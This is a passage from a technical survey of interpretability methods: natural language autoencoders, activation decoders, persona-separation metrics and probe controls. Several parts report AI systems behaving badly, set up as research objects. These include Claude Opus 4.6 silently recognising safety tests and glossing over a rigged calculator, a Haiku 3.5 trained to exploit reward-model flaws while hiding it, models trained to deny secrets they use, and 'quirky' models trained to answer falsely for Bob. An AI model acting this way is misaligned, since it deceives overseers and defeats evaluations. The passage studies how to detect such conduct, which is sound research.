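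The researchers also compared SAEs on real hidden states, where nobody knows the true directions. They tested ordinary SAEs against versions whose parts they had fixed at random values or kept close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for feature interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. One of the restrictions is fairly loose. It keeps each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which still lets the direction reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the scores are unreliable than that trained features are meaningless.

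### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the code with English text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns a hidden state into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into a hidden state. Training repeats four steps:

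1. Run the original model on some text and store a hidden state h, usually from about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt, in a place where a token's vector would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. Give only this description to the reconstructor, which produces a reconstruction ĥ.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to make ‖h − ĥ‖² smaller, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error.

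These steps don't require the description to be readable. Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense when given a hidden state as input, and some early training runs drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from the hidden states, and the reconstructor learned to produce the hidden states from the guesses. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to this style of writing. An NLA therefore needs no labels for what a hidden state contains, but its training starts from another model's guesses.

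The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Always answering with h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The warm start alone reached 0.3–0.4, and full training on three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

### What the descriptions turned up

The case studies pair the descriptions with independent checks. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

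In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a rigged calculator that returned 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. An analysis that traced the influence of individual SAE features supported this explanation.

An NLA can also be used to change a model's output. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the descriptions indicated that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's hidden state. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" instead, although only about half of the attempts worked properly.

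A similar edit changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions of a prompt that offered a reward for even numbers. Opus 4.6 had been giving even numbers to a user who asked for odd ones, and after the edit it gave odd ones more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state clearly affects the choice, but that it could equally represent the instructions or be a leaning towards a certain answer.

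The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without saying so. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, this method flagged 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% of responses in a test of destructive behaviour, but under 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic. It also rose when they pushed the hidden states towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it.

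Checking more tokens would flag more responses, so these percentages don't estimate how strongly the model suspects a test. Šekrst and Geld add that a state representing artificial prompts or the typical benchmark format would respond to the same changes, much as a property other than truth can satisfy CCS.

In the hardest evaluation, an auditing game, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models while hiding that it was doing so. The training produced odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and the agent had to discover the motive behind them all. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. SAEs trained on the same general text had features for individual habits but none for the motive.

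The result depended on which layer the NLA read, and descriptions from a later layer didn't mention reward models. The researchers also made the verbalizer from the secretive model itself, so its own weights contained the secret. A correct description therefore shows that the secret was somewhere in the model, but not necessarily in the hidden state being examined.

### Plausible descriptions can be false

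NLAs make many false claims, even about the text the model has just read. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% about names and 24% about details. Readers can easily catch these errors by checking the text, but false claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch, and the reconstruction score may not help.

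Šekrst and Geld illustrate the problem with a description that makes two claims: that a hidden state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the state, in which case the second could be false without harming the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims about a text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, however, deleting those on a related subject did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. The score thus seems to reward closeness to the subject, which usually goes along with accuracy.

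Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this one claim at a time on a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. Replacing a specific claim with a false one noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, since a similar check detected a topic known to be present in the hidden state only 28% of the time. Part of the problem may also be that the hidden states often held no details for the verbalizer to report, since probes recovered specific facts from them about a third as accurately as the general subject.

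Dingeto found a worse failure in small artificial models whose contents were fully known. The verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which a false word reliably stood for something else. A separately trained reconstructor mostly couldn't use these words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own NLAs. When they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstructions stayed nearly as good. But paraphrasing a description preserves its false claims, so this test mainly rules out codes that depend on exact wording.

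*How robust are natural language autoencoders* changed the warm start instead. In one experiment, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's guesses. Training removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstruction. In another experiment, they told Claude to make false guesses about the text.

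| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims before main training | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed hidden states almost equally well, although more than 99% of the second one's claims were false. Training removed useless statements but not false ones that carried information. One likely reason is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last token correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, reached 0.67. This experiment used one small model and little data, and its ordinary NLA was much less accurate than Anthropic's.

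Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for themes that recur across several tokens and then checking those themes by another method. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best where it is least needed, because a researcher can use the training data to check an explanation of why a model switched languages, but may have nothing against which to check a claim about a hidden objective.

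### Decoders that answer questions about hidden states

An older approach trains a decoder to answer questions about a hidden state in plain language. The questions can be about anything, so the researcher needn't fit a separate probe for each concept. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, made the training data by putting an instruction before an ordinary question, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" Another language model was given the instruction and wrote questions and answers about how the assistant would behave, including that it would speak like a pirate. The decoder, a copy of the model under study, learned to give those answers from the hidden states. In many examples it received only the hidden states from the ordinary question, so that it couldn't copy the instruction's words.

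The full dataset had 16,732 such examples. The decoder could then identify hidden instructions from the hidden states of a user's message 10.8 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4, which read both the message and the reply.

This is supervised training, although nobody labels hidden states by hand. The instruction identifies the condition, and the answers state what follows from it. The method assumes that the hidden states encode what the instruction asked for, and it can only supply answers for traits that somebody can request in a prompt. It therefore has no answers for a goal that nobody planted, and the same difficulty arises in training the reporter in the diamond example.

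*Activation Oracles* (2025) scaled the approach up to about one million examples. These included yes-or-no classification tasks and a task that needs no labels, predicting the text before or after a hidden state. A drawback of the second task is "text inversion", in which a decoder recovers the nearby text from the hidden state and answers from that. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the decoders' apparent successes to text inversion. The decoders' answers were also often too vague to test, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, the decoders confidently made them up.

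A simple control is to give a model the original text but not the hidden states. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some existing tests, such a model did as well as a decoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably also do well on their general evaluations of NLAs. A useful test therefore needs information that can't be inferred from the text.

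### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński and colleagues built such a test by training three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it.

| Secret | How the model gets it | What the auditor must guess |
|---|---|---|
| A word | Infers it from training conversations full of hints | The word, in one guess |
| The user's gender | Infers it from training replies that suit one gender | Male or female, in one guess |
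| An instruction, such as to reply in three sentences | Decodes it from an encoded line in the prompt | The instruction, in five guesses |

The auditor was another language model, smaller than the one it investigated. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it a single exchange and the output of one elicitation technique. They compared its success with that of an auditor given only the exchange.

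In ordinary conversations, where the replies contained clues, both the logit lens and SAEs helped in most settings. The same information from the original models, before they learned the secrets, helped little or not at all, so the improvement came from what the models had learned. Lists of tokens helped more than written descriptions of SAE features, perhaps because these secrets were mostly short and specific.

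When the prompts asked for the secret directly, the best output-only techniques did better than those that read hidden states. They were highly successful at recovering the user's gender and the encoded instruction. In these two settings, the logit lens and SAEs also gave better results than the exchange alone, but the improvement was smaller. No technique worked well for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse to answer without first representing the secret, so the hidden states don't contain it. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't always help, especially if the researcher reads them at the wrong moment.

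In an earlier version of the experiment, the models that kept a word or a gender secret were trained only on conversations related to that secret. This left such strong traces in their hidden states that internal techniques looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The researchers then mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. Even so, a secret that arises gradually over a long training process may be more spread out and harder to read than one added in a single step.

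Later work applied NLAs to models that hide a word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used verbalizers trained on the original models, which had never learned the secrets. Across twelve secretive models, the descriptions named the hidden word at 14–27% of token positions. Using verbalizers trained on the original models avoids the complication in Anthropic's auditing game, though a verbalizer could still have guessed the word from the hints. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead described the difference between a secretive model's hidden states and those of its original, and recovered the word for most models. If both models read the same text, subtracting one state from the other should cancel much of the hints' contribution, making guessing a less likely explanation.

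## Measuring how hidden states separate by persona or source

Researchers can subtract an original model's hidden states from those of its secretive copy only because they know which model produced each state. This knowledge is a condition tag, and it usually takes no extra work to get, since researchers choose the prompts, personas and sources in their own experiments. For example, they might ask a model 100 questions under each of nine persona instructions and store one hidden state per response. They can then use the tags to sort the 900 states into nine groups, measure how far apart the groups are, find a direction that distinguishes one persona from another, and train a probe to identify the persona behind a new state.

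These measurements neither require nor reveal the right answers to the questions. If the hidden states for a pirate persona lie far from those for a doctor persona, the distance could reflect vocabulary, tone or subject matter. It doesn't establish whether a persona also changes what the model represents as true.

### Five measures of separation

Let μ_A and μ_B be the average hidden states of two groups. The simplest measure is the distance between them:

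D = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖.

This distance depends on the scale of the hidden states. Multiplying every hidden state by ten makes the distance ten times as large, even though the groups overlap exactly as much as before. Hidden states tend to have larger norms at later layers because each layer adds to them, so raw distances at different layers are hard to compare.

The silhouette score corrects for scale. For a single state, let a be its average distance to the other states in its own group and b its average distance to the states in the nearest other group. Then

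s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

If a is 2 and b is 5, the score is 3/5 = 0.6. The average over all states is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

The separation index d′ scales the difference between the means by the spread within the groups. Along one direction, it is the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation within a group. For whole vectors it is

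d′ = √[(μ_A − μ_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_A − μ_B)],

where Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, which records how much the entries vary, and vary together, inside each group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions along which the groups are narrow. If both groups are bell-shaped with the same Σ, the best linear probe has an AUROC of Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 1 gives 0.76, a d′ of 2 gives 0.92 and a d′ of 3 gives 0.98.

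Held-out probe accuracy is the share of new states whose group a probe trained on the tags predicts correctly. The test states must be new because a hidden state has thousands of entries, and with fewer training examples than entries, a linear probe can almost always separate the training groups perfectly, even if the tags are random. Computing d′ is also difficult with so few examples, because Σ can't be inverted without either more examples than entries or some simplification.

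The Style Separability Index (SSI) is designed for experiments in which every persona answers the same questions. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Flow Regularization*, define it as

SSI = E_s[var_q(h^{q,s})] / E_q[var_s(h^{q,s})],

where h^{q,s} is the hidden state for question q and persona s, and E stands for an average. The numerator is the variance across questions within a persona, and the denominator is the variance across personas within a question. If these are 2 and 8, the index is 2/8 = 0.25. Lower values mean better separation. At 1, changing the persona moves the hidden state about as much as changing the question does.

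Peng and colleagues used the index to compare two ways of training Qwen3-32B to reply in nine personas. One was ordinary fine-tuning. The other added an objective that pushed each hidden state to carry information about the meaning of the upcoming text.

| Position in the response | SSI, ordinary fine-tuning | SSI, extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Token 2 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
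| Token 3 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Token 5 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Token 10 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Token 40 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The paper's main result is for the third token, where the two models differ most. By the fortieth token they are practically the same, so researchers need to report the token position along with any separation score.

### When the measures disagree

A study of how models encode traits and opinions shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, gave models statements that fit a persona and statements that don't, then compared the two groups at every layer. These are their results for agreeableness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

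| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 31 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between group centres | 0.403 | 27.57 | 68-fold |
| Calinski–Harabasz score (spread between groups relative to spread within them) | 341 | 3,265 | 9.6-fold |
| Silhouette score | 0.500 | 0.792 | 1.6-fold |

The 68-fold increase in distance occurs almost entirely in the later layers, but much of it may reflect longer vectors. The silhouette score already shows a good deal of separation at layer 1, where the model has done little processing of the text. The score still rises after that, so the later layers do separate the statements better, but by much less than the increase in distance suggests.

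The SSI can indicate poor separation even when a linear probe can tell the personas apart. Suppose that changing the question moves the hidden state along one direction, with a variance of 8, and changing the persona moves it along another, with a variance of 2. The index is 4, a poor result, but a linear probe can identify every persona correctly using only the second direction. The index also depends on which questions the researcher picks. Replacing varied questions with similar ones lowers the numerator, and so improves the index, without changing how the model represents the personas.

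Once probe accuracy reaches 100%, it can't distinguish groups that barely avoid overlapping from groups that are far apart, but d′ and the silhouette score can.

Even two measures that both scale by the spread can differ. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, divides the distance between means by the total spread within the groups:

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖ / √[½(tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B)],

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all the entries. Take hidden states with only two entries, and two groups whose means differ by 1 in each entry. Within each group, let the first entry have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the second a standard deviation of 5, and let them vary independently. Then S is √2/√25.04, or about 0.28, while d′ is √(25 + 0.04), or about 5.0. The first entry separates the groups almost perfectly, but S treats the noise in the second as though it mattered equally.

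### Mean differences and fitted classifiers

The difference between the two groups' means, μ_A − μ_B, can serve as a probe. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) points out that this takes labelled examples but no optimisation. Linear discriminant analysis uses Σ⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B) instead, and logistic regression adjusts its weights to classify the training examples well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the line between the means may not be the direction that best separates the groups, in which case a fitted classifier can do better.

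In the two-entry example, the mean difference gives both entries equal weight, so noise from the second obscures the separation in the first. If the groups are bell-shaped, the mean difference has an AUROC of about 0.61. Linear discriminant analysis gives nearly all the weight to the first entry and has an AUROC above 0.999.

The mean difference usually does better on real hidden states. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), a logistic probe for whether answers were correct came within 2.1 percentage points of the mean difference in every test when both used the same fifty or so labelled examples. But a fitted probe can learn little about the shape of the groups from so few examples.

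Henry compared the mean difference with logistic regression on 17 concepts, such as sarcasm and formality, in six models, giving each method 400 training examples. On new examples, the mean difference averaged an AUROC of 0.965 and logistic regression averaged 0.998. The gap came mostly from a minority of cases. Logistic regression added 0.002 where the mean difference reached 0.99, but 0.119 where it fell below 0.95. A poor result from a mean difference is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

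The mean-difference method needs labels, although Henry calls it "unsupervised" in contrast to a trained classifier. It starts from pairs of sentences and requires knowing which sentence in each pair expresses the concept. If every pair differs by +1 along the right direction, swapping the labels in half the pairs brings the average difference to 0. In Henry's own data, about 72% of the pairs for one concept, data theft, had their labels reversed, and Henry had to extract that direction again after correcting them. In the simple example, reversing 72% of the labels would give an average of −0.44, so the extracted direction would point the wrong way.

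PCA on the differences within pairs, without centring, can do without these labels, as Vicidomini proved for the truth axis. If d is the difference within a pair and δ is the average of d, PCA looks for the direction along which

average of ddᵀ = Cov(d) + δδᵀ

is largest. When the pairs all differ in much the same way, δδᵀ dominates and PCA finds the mean difference. When they differ in many ways, Cov(d) can lead it elsewhere. In Henry's tests, PCA's AUROC averaged only 0.005 to 0.007 lower, depending on the layer, and the gap widened as the two directions diverged. The tests used carefully matched pairs, which favour the mean difference.

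For personas, whether the data has no labels at all or only lacks truth labels matters more than the choice of method. A condition tag can serve as a persona label, so anyone who has tags can use either the mean difference or a fitted classifier.

A mean difference can also be unreliable even when a probe does well. Henry reports that trained probes in Gemma-2-2B identified the concepts in new examples with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.999. But when Henry estimated each mean difference twice, from separate halves of the pairs, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.97 in seven other models. Henry estimates that Gemma-2-2B needs about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction.

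### Where personas separate

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest map of personas, covering 275 characters played by Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The characters range from consultants and jesters to ghosts and hive minds. The researchers wrote five instructions for each character and asked the same 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per character. Another language model judged whether each response was in character, and the researchers discarded those that weren't. They then averaged the middle-layer hidden states over all tokens in the remaining responses. This gave each character up to two vectors, one for responses where the model fully took on the role and one for responses where it did so only partly.

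PCA on these vectors found a similar first component in all three models. Characters such as bards and ghosts lay at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay at the other. Characters' scores on this component correlated above 0.92 between any two models. When each component was scaled from 0 to 1 between its most extreme characters, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the consultant end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of the next nine.

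Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the average hidden state of the default Assistant minus the average hidden state of the characters the model fully played. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first principal component was above 0.71 in every model. They recommend this definition because another model's first component might be something else. Pushing hidden states away from the Assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities fully, so the axis affects what a model does as well as describing it.

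The axis may exist before the model is trained as an assistant. The researchers ran the same responses through the base version of Gemma and found nearly identical components. But because both versions processed the same text, some of the similarity may come from the characters' distinctive language.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies the mean difference to single traits, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. An automated procedure writes prompts that encourage or discourage a trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average hidden states of responses that show the trait and responses that don't. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the hidden state's position along this vector before the response began predicted how strongly the response would show the trait. Separation measured before the response can't come from the response's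 wording, although it can still come from the prompt's.

Personas can share many features even when a model's hidden states separate by persona. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden states of Gemma-3-4B-IT into features. They compared the default Assistant, four assigned personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy) and characters in stories that the model wrote. The personas kept many features associated with the Assistant, most of which were nearly absent from the stories. For example, a feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona, including the dog.

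The Assistant and all four personas shared fewer features deeper in the model, with 24 in common at layer 9 of 34 and only 9 at layer 22. These counts understate what the personas have in common, because the researchers had already filtered out features that were about equally active everywhere. Features for tone and subject matter, such as "teacher" or "childlike", mostly appeared at the later layers.

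Two features at layer 9 seemed to distinguish speaking as a detached assistant from speaking from inside a character. One was active in 7.7% of the Assistant's samples, but in at least 90% of the samples for each persona and all of the requested stories. The other was active in 4.3% of the Assistant's samples and nearly all of those for three personas, but only 45% of those for the teacher, whose style was closest to the Assistant's. A single feature may therefore separate some personas from the Assistant much better than others.

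Cintas and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Granite-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct read statements rather than play characters. The statements covered 14 traits, ethical theories and political views. The hidden states for matching and non-matching statements were farthest apart in the final third of the layers.

The researchers also looked for the entries of Llama's last-layer state that best marked each persona. The five ethical theories shared 17.6% of all entries, while the four political views shared 9.4% and had more entries of their own. Statements that were easy to distinguish from their opposites weren't always easy to distinguish from those of other personas. When the researchers searched for agreeable statements among disagreeable ones, over 99% of the statements they flagged were agreeable. When they searched among statements expressing other personality traits, only 42%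 were, though this figure also depends on how many agreeable statements the test contained.

A source can also be a participant in a conversation. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied how Qwen3-32B tracks several characters described one after another in a text. They trained four linear classifiers to read a character's trait from the hidden state, and a router to choose which classifier to use at each position. They describe the discovery of these "slots" as unsupervised because the training didn't specify how to divide the positions among the classifiers, but it did use the correct traits as labels.

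One classifier learned to identify the traits of the character being described, and another those of the previous character, using nearly unrelated directions. When the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, no classifier consistently corresponded to either speaker. One instead identified traits that the current speaker had mentioned in earlier turns, whether that speaker was the user or the assistant. A probe for what the user said might therefore work during the user's turn but fail during the assistant's, because the direction changes with the speaker.

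Directions also change with depth. Henry divided each model's layers into stretches around each peak in a concept's separation, and compared the mean-difference directions at the start and end of each stretch. Across 17 concepts and 29 models, the average cosine was 0.285, so the directions had little in common. Some of this difference is noise, since estimates are less reliable where separation is low. Even so, when a probe loses accuracy several layers later, the information may still be present in a different direction.

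These studies don't identify one best layer for personas. Lu and colleagues chose the middle layer for most of their analysis. Danilov and colleagues left out the last layer available to them because interventions there had little effect. Only Cintas and colleagues compared every layer, and they did so for statements the models read. Henry tested the rule of reading each direction just after its stretch ends. In 69% of cases, removing the direction there reduced separation at the end of the model more than removing it at the peak did. But it reduced separation more than removal at other layers of similar depth in only 53% of cases, hardly better than chance.

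### When the persona and the format coincide

A probe can separate hidden states perfectly without detecting the property a researcher has in mind. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (looking for the best explanation) differently. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt for 250 problems of each kind. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out problems.

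All the deductive problems came from one dataset, LogiQA 2.0, all the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge, and all the abductive ones from αNLI. "Deductive" was therefore just another name for "from LogiQA". The datasets also differ in subject matter, wording and layout, and the αNLI problems have two answer options where the others have four. The researchers ran four checks:

1. They trained a probe to name the dataset, and it also reached 100%. This had to happen, because the two sets of labels are identical.
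2. They tried to predict the kind of reasoning from the number of answer options alone. They report an accuracy of 33.3%, the same as guessing. A rule that recognised αNLI by its two options and guessed between the other datasets would score about 67%, so this check seems not to have worked as intended.
3. They compared only the two datasets with four options. The probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of options can't explain everything.
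4. They used regression to predict each hidden state from the dataset's name, the number of options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. A probe on what remained scored about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

The last check can't establish Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that format explains the entire separation. Each dataset contained only one kind of reasoning, so subtracting the average effect of the dataset also subtracts the average effect of the reasoning. If deductive problems sat at +5 along some direction, the regression would move their average to 0 whether the +5 came from LogiQA's layout or from a real representation of deduction. The researchers acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal. Their experiment does show that the original 100% result was not evidence for a representation of reasoning.

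They offer two further pieces of evidence. The model's written reasoning matched the intended kind in 42.5% of cases, not far above the 33.3% expected by chance. They also pushed hidden states from one kind of reasoning towards another on problems the model had got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions, and five of the 20 random directions did at least as well. But this second test used at most 15 problems, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

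Persona experiments can fail in the same way. If the pirate answers questions about ships and the doctor answers questions about medicine, a probe can identify the persona from the topic. The late peak in Sahoo and colleagues' experiment is also a reason to be cautious about layer findings, because differences between datasets can be easiest to read at a late layer too.

### Controls

The best protection is to cross the conditions, so that every persona answers the same questions and every source covers the same topics. The researcher can then subtract each question's average over the S personas:

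h̃^{q,s} = h^{q,s} − (1/S) Σ_s′ h^{q,s′}.

This removes whatever the personas' states have in common for that question, including its topic and layout. Unlike the regression on dataset names, it keeps the average differences between personas. Lu and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both gave every character the same questions. If each persona had its own questions, no later calculation can substitute for this design.

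Crossing doesn't control for the wording of the persona instruction. Danilov and colleagues therefore replaced "You are" with "You're" or "Respond as", and kept only features that stayed active in at least 40% of the samples under each wording. For stories, they also ran a stronger test in which the model continued an existing story instead of writing one on request. About 60% of the features found only in stories failed, apparently because they had more to do with starting a story on request than with speaking as a character.

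Several other checks are cheap once the hidden states are available:

| Control | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Train probes for source, length and layout on the same states | The persona probe may be reading one of these |
| Test on questions and instruction wordings absent from training | The probe may have learned particular topics or phrases |
| Run the probe at layer 0, or on word counts | The difference may already be visible in the text |
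| Shuffle the tags within each question and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of layer | The best of many layers may look good by luck |
| Estimate the direction from two separate halves of the data | The direction may be unstable |
| Compare an intervention with random directions of the same length | Any disturbance of that size may have the same effect |

Bogdan and Lindsey put all the hidden states from one prompt on the same side of the train-test split, and Henry kept both sentences of a pair together. Otherwise, a probe could score well just because the test texts closely resembled its training texts.

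Regression can still control for a variable that differs within each group, such as response length. Sahoo and colleagues suggest repeating their analysis after regressing out only length and the number of options. But the number of options never varies within a dataset, so regressing it out would erase most of the average difference between αNLI and the other two datasets.

### When the tags are missing

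A collection of old chat logs may contain many personas with no record of which persona produced which text. Clustering and PCA can still find structure in the hidden states, but they don't show what that structure represents. In Sahoo and colleagues' data, the three kinds of problem formed three clean clusters, which someone without the problem labels could easily have mistaken for three ways of reasoning.

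Personas may also not be the largest source of variation in hidden states. Lu and colleagues found that their persona components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance across 18,777 ordinary chat responses. They attribute the rest to content and syntax. Their PCA separated personas clearly because they first used tags identifying the character behind each response to average many responses per character, which cancelled most of the variation between questions.

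Even when a principal component corresponds to personas, its sign is arbitrary. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) sets the sign of each component by a majority vote of labelled examples. For personas, a few responses tagged by persona could be used the same way. They could also show whether the clusters correspond to personas, provided the tagged responses cover the same topics under each persona. If every response tagged as a pirate is about ships, clusters that match the tags perfectly could still reflect topic rather than persona.

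## Telling the model's own judgement from a persona's or an instruction's

Even when hidden states separate by persona, it is unclear whose belief a truth probe detects. Suppose a model plays a medieval astronomer and states that the Sun orbits the Earth. A truth probe's score for this claim could depend on the correct answer, the astronomer's opinion, or the word the model is about to produce. The three nearly always agree on ordinary prompts, so a probe fitted to those prompts could have learned any of them. Researchers need cases where the three disagree to find out which it learned, as Farquhar and colleagues arranged by giving Alice opinions of her own.

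### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced models that answer correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob", the kind EleutherAI used to test VINC-S. The team made 96 of these "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 datasets.

Bob's errors follow rules. In the addition dataset, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks that 13 + 24 is 47. In the dataset about capitals, he believes that the largest city in a region is its capital. These rules make his answers a separate property from the truth. If he had given the opposite of every correct answer, a probe for his answers would have been a truth probe with its sign reversed.

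Mallen and colleagues fitted linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly, and tested them on Bob's, where it often answers incorrectly. In the hardest test, they fitted the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check only the easy answers and the model is untruthful about the hard ones.

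Probes in the middle layers usually continued to give the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes switched to the model's output. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer ℓ that met the condition

AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5).

If the best layer reaches 0.90 on Alice's prompts, for example, the rule picks the first layer to reach 0.88.

They measured success by the share of a performance gap that a probe recovered:

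share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor, 0.53 on average, came from probes trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, came from probes trained on the correct answers to Alice's hard questions.

| Probe | Fitted on Alice's easy questions | Fitted on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | 75% | – |
| Difference between means, with labels | 69% | – |
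| Logistic regression, with labels | 68% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on pair differences | 54% | 36% |

The methods that need no labels did much worse with access to all the questions, although they should have benefited from using data that nobody can label. A likely reason is that the full dataset also contains Bob's answers, which give the search another consistent property to find. The wording of the prompt also mattered. On Mistral-7B, ending every prompt by asking whether the statement was factually correct raised PCA's share on the full dataset from 35% to 67%.

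One advantage of CCS and PCA was that their accuracy on Alice's easy questions was a good guide to their accuracy on Bob's hard ones, so researchers could recognise a bad probe early. A labelled probe from a late layer could do very well on Alice's questions and then predict Bob's answers on Bob's questions.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without working out the correct ones. They recorded the probe scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions and measured how far a new question's scores were from that pattern. With most kinds of probe, this distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. The detector did worse on datasets where the models had barely learned to answer differently for the two names, so it was not just detecting the name "Bob".

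These experiments made the problem easier because fine-tuning rewarded the models for correct answers whenever Alice appeared, so they had practised working out those answers in almost the same prompts. A model whose training never rewarded the truth might represent it less clearly.

### What role-play does to a truth probe

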